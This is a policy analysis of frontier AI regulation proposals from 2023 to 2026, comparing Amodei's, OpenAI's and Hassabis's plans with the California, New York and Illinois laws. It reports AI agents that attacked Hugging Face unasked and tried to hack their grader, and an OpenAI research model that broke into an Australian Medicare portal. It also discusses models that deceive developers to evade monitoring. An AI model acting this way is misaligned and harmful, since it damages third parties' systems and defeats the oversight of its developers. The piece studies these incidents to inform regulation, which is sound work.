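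Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview has now made the cyber risk real, and that serious loss-of-control risks may follow soon. He therefore wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. He compares AI with airplanes, cars and drugs because the modern economy depends on them and they can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates a technology of this kind without trying to suppress it.

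He says AI might eventually threaten humanity as a whole, as nuclear material does, and that governments would then need harsher measures. But he thinks it would be a mistake to write those rules now, for the same reason it would have been a mistake to write the present ones in 2024.

His support for regulation depends on the field. He wants drug regulators to approve treatments faster as AI produces more of them, because in medicine he worries more that rules will delay benefits than that they will miss risks. He also wants safeguards against political favoritism in any decision to block a model, since he doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of powerful AI.

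Amodei's argument is strongest on cyber risk, where testers can now measure the danger directly. It is weaker on the other risks his proposed law would cover, because he only predicts those. His 2024 objection that nobody yet knows what to test for still partly applies to them. His account also leaves out that he recommended compulsory testing in 2023, with the same comparison to airplanes. He asked for strict rules, retreated when he saw how hard they were to write, and later returned to them, rather than moving steadily from light rules to strict ones as evidence accumulated.

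The plan to learn from disclosure played a smaller part in Amodei's change of mind than the essay implies. California's law had been in force for only a few months when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, so the disclosure laws had had little time to produce the evidence he wanted from them. The findings that changed his mind came from the company's own work.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited because AI testers have nothing like the physical standards for aircraft designs, which engineers have refined for decades. A model that passes today may fail next month if someone finds a new way around its safeguards. An AI agency like the FAA would have to develop much of its technical knowledge while already making decisions.

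### Amodei's call to slow down

By September, Amodei wanted to control how fast companies improved their models as well as how they released them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that if this continued unchecked, AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control it.

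The second reason was that a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for these figures, so they are evidence of little beyond how seriously he takes the danger. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

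His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, written for a privacy professionals' association, that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered that US organizations were "fearmongering."

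Amodei also explained why he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He said current models show many of the problems that safety researchers need to study. He believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

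Anthropic's own conduct did not fully match the plan. White reported that the company had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. If testing is voluntary, developers can withdraw a government tester's access at any time, which is one of the better arguments for the mandatory testing Amodei wants.

### The November letter

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation on November 30. He proposed five principles:

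- **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess a new frontier model each time it began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models. Government could block a release, and it could also block training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, much as banks admit resident examiners.
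- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

This goes well beyond Amodei's June essay, which asked for government power over the deployment of models. He now treats a model as dangerous while it is still inside the company, where it could escape control or be stolen. Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train. If that is right, Amodei is now asking for roughly the scheme Altman described to the Senate in 2023.

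The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei says AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, mostly in mundane ways such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could design its own successor, and that successor the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks any company would be reckless to allow this, which may soon be possible. A fixed delay separates the two cases with a rule that a regulator can check, without anyone having to decide which uses of AI in research are harmless.

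On pacing, he had considered capping the computing power companies devote to improving capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because, in Parekh's summary, they reward developers for making models safer and do not just slow them down. He would also leave states mostly free to go further than federal law and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, a delay that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also postponed a major training run by six weeks.

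These steps would probably have modest effects. Lifland (2026) estimated them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* with a forecasting model from his research group, the AI Futures Project. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland stresses, and depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development, but they make it fairly clear that a short wait is useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

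Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and thinks the waiting period is promising. He mainly objects that safety research needs many years of delay, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore halt AI research and development as soon as possible and use the halt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. The two men disagree mostly about that last claim. Amodei's plan might provide enough time if safety requires a year or two of extra work, but no domestic law could provide ten years.

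Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts the claim because, he writes, Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that competitors copy its safety practices, because they respond by racing to build more powerful systems as well.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Yet in September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported his call to slow down. Altman called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. But supporting a general direction and one voluntary measure is much easier than accepting a federal agency that can stop a training run, and their replies do not show that they would accept one.

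### Hassabis

Hassabis spoke mainly about international institutions in 2023. He argued that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He said it could start with a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and might later add an international research center and an inspection agency.

The proposal in his July 2026 essay is more practical because a single government could carry it out. He models his proposed industry-funded standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency.

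His plan is the mildest of the three because developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. The financial body has power over American brokerage firms because nearly all of those that deal with the public must belong to it. A standards body for AI would have no such power until Congress or a federal agency made its reviews mandatory. Starting voluntarily would still let it hire staff and try its tests before anyone's product depended on the results, which addresses Amodei's earlier worry about setting requirements too soon.

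In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Hassabis replied that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment," but thought parts of the plan needed another look. White does not report which parts.

### Musk, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang

Musk has called for government oversight longer and more consistently than most of his competitors, though in much less detail. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. That September he told reporters after a Senate forum that AI needed a referee. In August 2024 he backed California's S.B. 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, and xAI signed the White House accord two weeks later. He has been more selective about other kinds of regulation. In 2025 xAI accepted only the safety and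 security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and criticized other parts of the code as harmful to innovation.

In August 2024 Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, argued in *The Economist* that governments should regulate known harms, but that regulating theoretical ones in advance would stifle open-source AI. Meta refused to sign any of the European code in 2025. Zuckerberg's latest statement, at the White House in September 2026, was more accommodating. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. He was describing a voluntary accord, so the remark shows support for audits but does not commit him to a law requiring them.

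Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supports independent safety evaluators but has been less enthusiastic about slowing down. According to White, Nadella said in his 2026 reply to Amodei that companies also need to spread AI's benefits faster across countries and communities, and that a handful of organizations must not control the technology. Microsoft wanted stricter rules in May 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, proposed that a new government agency license highly capable models and the data centers that run them. If only a few rich companies could obtain such a license, it might add to the concentration of control that Nadella warned against.

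Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the industry's most prominent opponent of Amodei's approach. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers should work in the open to make the technology safe. In December 2025 he told reporters that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt and that a single federal standard would be wiser. Parekh writes that the two men were on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. Amodei wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips, which Nvidia sells. Huang attended the White House meeting in September with Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported, and Nvidia signed the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord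 as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is much closer to Huang's view than to Amodei's. Huang was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

### Chronology of positions

| Date | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models |
| May 2023 | Altman | A federal agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability, with safety standards and independent audits |
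| May 2023 | Microsoft | Government licensing of highly capable models and their data centers |
| July 2023 | Amodei | Compulsory safety tests before public release |
| October 2023 | Hassabis | International bodies, starting with one like the UN climate panel |
| July–August 2024 | Amodei and Anthropic | Changes to S.B. 1047, then cautious support |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | No S.B. 1047, and federal rules instead |
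| August 2024 | Musk | Passage of S.B. 1047 |
| August 2024 | Zuckerberg | No advance regulation of theoretical harms from open-source AI |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | A voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws |
| May 2025 | Altman | No requirement for government approval before release |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | A federal disclosure law for the largest developers, without rigid technical standards |
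| December 2025 | Huang | One federal standard in place of separate state laws |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Mandatory outside testing and federal power to block or reverse a release |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | A federal framework with testing, independent assessment and incident reporting |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, voluntary at first |
| September 2026 | Lehane, for OpenAI | Mandatory national rules for a handful of frontier developers before Congress adjourns |
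| September 2026 | Amodei | A slower pace of development, embedded evaluators and international coordination |
| September 2026 | Musk | Support for Amodei's call to slow down |
| September 2026 | Nadella | Independent evaluators, along with a faster and wider spread of AI's benefits |
| September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Several layers of auditing and controls under a voluntary accord |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Federal power over training and internal use as well as release, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
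| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Shared limits on AI capability that rise as developers demonstrate safeguards, with no stated role for government |

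## Which developers would be covered and what they would disclose

A frontier AI law must define which companies it covers. Legislators can base the definition on the model, the company's size, or both. Anthropic's 2026 framework and the laws of California, New York and Illinois use both. OpenAI wants a definition based on what a model can do, but it has not proposed a numerical threshold.

### The coverage tests

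Anthropic proposes regulating developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might work better.

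Anthropic's vaguer July 2025 proposal would have covered only established developers of the most capable models, with example cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The 2026 version raises the revenue cutoff fivefold and adds a fixed computing threshold.

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times Anthropic's. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's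 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as S.B. 315, repeat these definitions almost word for word.

The states count a developer's revenue from any business and ignore its spending. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, but it also counts research spending. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would not be a large developer under the states' definition, but Anthropic's test would cover it once its research budget passed $1 billion.

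Under the state laws, a company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so smaller ones have much less reason to comply.

OpenAI's blueprint would require government evaluations of "the most capable frontier models" and regular outside assessments of developers above capability thresholds that policymakers would set. Lehane would also limit the rules to a handful of well-funded laboratories.

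### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

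6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 2% above Anthropic's threshold and about a tenth of the states' threshold. A developer could reach the states' threshold of 10^26 operations by training a model with 300 billion parameters on about 56 trillion tokens.

Suppose two companies each train the smaller model. One earns $5 billion a year from AI and spends $2 billion on research. The other releases its models with open weights, earns $20 million and spends $150 million.

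| Test | Large company | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Covered | Not covered, because its revenue and spending are too low |
| Anthropic, 2025 (sample figures) | Probably covered | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | This model is not covered | This model is not covered |
| The same state laws, if the model took ten times the compute | Full duties | Basic duties, without the main penalties |
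| OpenAI, 2026 | Depends on what the model can do | Probably not covered, because the developer is not well resourced |

The two models could be equally dangerous, and the open-weight one would be harder to control, but Anthropic's test covers only the large company. The reason for a size test is the cost of compliance. A company with $5 billion in revenue can easily pay for a compliance department, while a small laboratory might have to take researchers off other work.

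The example also shows how abrupt a compute threshold is. If the large company trained on 16.5 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, its model would be almost as capable but would fall just below Anthropic's threshold.

### What the thresholds miss

Few models clearly exceed the states' threshold. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, so Anthropic's lower threshold would cover many more models if their developers were also large enough.

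The count of three is probably too low, because developers often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under S.B. 53 even though none of its models was on the list. Regulators have the same trouble determining compute, so a law that relies on it should require developers to disclose it, at least confidentially.

Better training methods are a bigger problem. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of Anthropic's threshold, yet V3 was the base for the reasoning model that alarmed American developers in January 2025. A developer can also improve a model's answers without adding training compute by letting it work longer on each problem.

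Distillation makes capable models even cheaper to produce. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators later removed the provision. CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made by other techniques. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would instead cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer spent more than $100 million on training models in the previous 12 months. That would cover some cheap models from companies with large research programs but exempt most start-ups.

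When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law focused on the largest models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. The legislature acknowledged this risk in S.B. 53 but left it for later legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Union is more flexible because its AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk and apply the strictest duties to it.

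OpenAI's capability-based approach would avoid these gaps in principle, but it is harder to administer. A company can estimate its compute and revenue before it starts training, but it can't know what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. A small developer would therefore have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied. The best solution is probably to use compute and spending as the ordinary test, and to allow other models to be added if government testers find them dangerous.

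### OpenAI's case for sparing open-weight models

Lehane defends his exception for open-weight models by arguing that most of them are not at the frontier and compete on cost, speed and the control they give users. They can help defenders in cybersecurity, and they suit organizations that must keep their data in their own country or on their own machines. He fears that rules written for frontier laboratories would weaken competition, protect the current market leaders and push development overseas.

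This is a good argument against imposing every frontier duty on every open-weight developer. Some duties would be impossible to meet, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw copies of a model that other people run on their own computers. The argument is weaker against disclosure, because a small laboratory could test a model for biological and cyber dangers and publish a summary without restricting anyone's use of the model.

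Lehane also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become broadly available. AISI found that they lag closed models by only a few months on cyber tasks, which supports that forecast. A permanent exemption based on company size would therefore exempt models about as capable as those that led the AI companies to ask for regulation. Congress could instead require a short set of tests before anyone releases the weights of a model above a capability threshold, and pay for the tests when the developer is small.

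### What developers would have to publish and report

Anthropic's 2026 framework would require a covered developer to publish three kinds of document, including a safety framework and system cards for some new models. The safety framework would explain how the company evaluates and reduces each of the four main risks, name the executive responsible and describe how the company can change the document. A new model would need a system card only if it is materially more capable in one of the risk areas than the company's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

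The third document is a risk report, due at least every six months, on all the models the company offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would describe how someone could use the models to cause harm, what the company has done to prevent this and how much risk remains. Anthropic says outsiders should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion from public information. This standard is demanding because companies could still redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

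The company would also certify to a federal agency each year that it had followed its safety framework, and would report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The state laws have most of the same elements, with some important differences:

| | Anthropic's 2026 framework | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
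| Public report on a new model | If materially more capable or less protected | Yes, also after substantial changes | Yes, also after substantial changes | Yes, also after substantial changes |
| Regular risk reports | Public, every six months | Confidential, on internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California |
| Yearly check | Certification by the developer, plus regular outside evaluation | None | None | Independent audit from 2028 |
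| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | A federal agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks | None | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Maximum main penalty | No figure, but rises with revenue and repeated violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

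New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. In both states, large developers will also have to file a statement naming their owners and contacts for officials, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

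The largest difference between the state laws is Illinois's audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit. The whistleblower rules in Illinois and California are very similar, although the law firm describes Illinois's as stronger. Both states require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter.

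The special whistleblower protections in both states cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point because it covers all employees and contractors. CSIS calls New York's removal of its whistleblower provisions a missed opportunity, since these protections cost little and safety researchers widely consider them effective.

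The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue and 0.02% of $5 billion. These companies might worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general. Fines that scale with global revenue, as Anthropic suggests, would deter them more reliably.

All three states keep individual incident reports confidential. They will publish yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality protects security details and may encourage companies to be candid, but it means the public will learn about most incidents late and in little detail.

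### The Medicare portal case

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

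Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives a timeline based on OpenAI's account and press reports. The model had found a way to make the server run its instructions without a private account or password. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing activity after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On September 10, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day and alerted the country's cyber intelligence agency on September 15.

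Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The incident is a useful test of the reporting rules, although nobody misused the model. If OpenAI made the discovery on August 15, it sent its email 26 days later, after both a 72-hour deadline (August 18) and a 15-day deadline (August 30) would have expired. But these deadlines would apply only if OpenAI had to report the incident, and it probably did not.

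**California.** S.B. 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Assuming that the research model was large enough to count as a frontier model, the law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
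- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The published facts do not fit any of these. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach to California. Any report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lets officials pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the victim.

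The New York and Illinois laws use the same four categories, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have helped even if the laws had been in force. But New York's office could have shared a report more freely, because it may send one to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

Anthropic's framework would require developers to report theft of model weights or malicious changes to them even if nobody was hurt, which is broader than California's rule. Its other reporting categories are close to California's. Under it, OpenAI would probably not have had to tell the federal agency about the Medicare breach, and the framework includes no duty to tell the victim.

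OpenAI's June blueprint includes "dangerous model behavior" among the incidents that companies should report, a category that could easily include the breach. However, the blueprint covers only incidents involving deployed models, and the breach involved a research model.

On September 9, the day before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, Lehane published a proposal for a rule that fits the case much better. It would require a company to promptly notify affected organizations in writing if one of its models, during development or testing, got around their security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

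Lehane's rule would very likely have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia, because the model bypassed the portal's security and reached non-public files. But he doesn't define "prompt," and a company could argue that a particular intrusion was not material. He also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but has not yet specified which ones. Congress could set the deadline by giving companies 72 hours to send an initial notice, with details to follow. Services Australia would then have learned of the intrusion about three weeks earlier. The law should also require the company to alert the national cybersecurity agency, so that the warning does not depend on who reads a public inbox.

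Faster notice would still have cut the delay by less than half, because about 58 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI noticed what its model had done. No reporting deadline can start until someone detects the incident, so it may be more valuable to adopt Lehane's other suggestion and require developers by law to monitor their models for this kind of behavior.

The same narrow definitions would also miss most misuse. The 2025 espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code, for example, caused no known deaths, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion in damage. The state laws would probably not have required Anthropic to report a campaign like this, which it disclosed voluntarily. A successful intrusion into another organization's network is not a minor incident, and officials need that kind of warning before a catastrophe happens. Legislators still have a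 good reason to exclude minor incidents, because a small office could not review thousands of them.

### Whether developers would set their own standard

Critics object that disclosure laws let each company write the rules it must follow, which is largely true of the state laws. S.B. 53 requires a large developer to explain in a framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities and decides what to do about them, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company takes on more legal risk by making precise commitments than by promising little.

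Anthropic answers that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can then see whether the company has weakened its commitments, which could embarrass it or prompt legislators to act, but the requirement does not stop a company from weakening them.

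Anthropic's compliance shows the limits of this approach. It wrote a separate document to satisfy S.B. 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that may go beyond the law. The state could fine Anthropic for violating the compliance document, but not simply for breaking a stricter promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The company would still be liable if it misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Keeping the two documents separate is a sensible response to the law, and other companies have the same incentive to put their most ambitious promises in voluntary policies that the state can't enforce.

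Mandatory disclosure would still improve on current practice, because companies now differ greatly in what they test. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Anthropic's 2026 framework would require every covered developer to test for all four of its listed risks and publish a summary of the results, so outsiders could compare companies. But companies would still set their own safety standards unless an independent evaluator or a government agency could reject a company's conclusion that the remaining risk was acceptable.

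## Who would test the models before release

Anthropic would leave most of the outside testing to private evaluators, OpenAI to CAISI, and Hassabis to a new organization funded mostly by the industry.

Outsiders can evaluate a model or audit the company that built it. In an evaluation, testers ask the model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a simulated network, and see how far it gets and whether its safeguards stop it. An audit checks whether the company did what it promised, so a company that promised very little can pass one and still release a dangerous model.

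### Anthropic's independent evaluators

Under Anthropic's June framework, the developer tests its own models first and describes the results in its system cards and risk reports. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would work in three steps:

1. The evaluator receives the unredacted risk report and system cards, along with access to the company's most capable models.
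2. It questions the company about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe, and the company must give reasonable answers.
3. It publishes a review of the latest risk report. The review covers how rigorous the analysis is, whether the company was right to redact what it did, and whether the evaluator disagrees about the level of risk.

The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish nearly anything, including complaints about how the company treated it during the evaluation. That freedom matters because this part of the plan puts pressure on developers mainly through bad reviews.

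The framework's weakness is that it does not require the evaluator to finish its review before a model launches. The evaluator reviews a report that comes out every six months. A developer could release a much more capable model in the second month, with only its own system card, and the outside review might follow four months later. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so capabilities could change substantially in that time. Amodei's November outline, which would have government agencies or licensed organizations test frontier models, is closer to a pre-release check.

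### OpenAI's government evaluation

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would also test their own models, but CAISI would then evaluate the most capable ones before public release. It would examine a model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains when customers use the finished product. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop the release. The company would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded. Minor updates would not need a new evaluation.

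This duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint does not specify who would decide when it did. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, or for any similar reason, the company could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's deadline is understandable, since a small agency could otherwise hold up every major product in the industry. But Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems better because it limits the delay without rewarding a company for submitting its model at a busy time. The review period should also start only when the developer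 has given the testers everything they need.

Two further checks would cover what a pre-release evaluation misses. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law and follow their own safety frameworks. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. These assessors would examine powerful models in internal use, the company's security, and progress toward AI systems that improve themselves. They would report to CAISI, but the blueprint does not require them to publish their findings.

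The assessments of internal use matter because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. The OpenAI model that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was a research model, so a test scheduled just before public release would not have prevented the breach.

### Hassabis's standards body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) explains that the firms FINRA regulates pay for it and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

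In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a similar body for AI. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whether open or closed and whichever country it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

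The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on matters of national security. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months, because models quickly become too capable for them. Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

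Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money because the body would need expensive computing power and have to compete with AI companies for staff. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He would fill it with winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and other experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

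The comparison with FINRA works better for funding than for testing. FINRA mainly polices how firms behave, using established rules and records. The new body would have to predict whether a product that nobody has used is dangerous. Hassabis's gradual start allows for this, but he does not explain who would decide when the tests were good enough to become mandatory. The companies would have a strong interest in that decision.

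| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, then a private evaluator | The developer, then CAISI | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Access | The most capable models, unredacted reports and answers to questions | Not specified | The model, in a form not specified |
| When | Regularly, but not before every release | Before public release, within a legal deadline | Up to 30 days before release |
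| Who pays | Probably the developer, or else a common fund or the government | The government for CAISI, and developers for yearly audits | Mostly the industry |
| What the public sees | The evaluator's review | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Model cards from developers, but no stated duty to publish test results |

The gaps on access could matter a great deal. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off to measure what it could do. A tester with only the public version would learn how well the safeguards worked but could underestimate how dangerous the model would be if someone defeated them or stole it. A federal law should guarantee testers access to both versions.

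### The June 2026 executive order

The current federal arrangement, set out in Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is voluntary. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for May 21 but postponed it over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

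Federal agencies had 60 days to design the system. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government together choose these organizations, which get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

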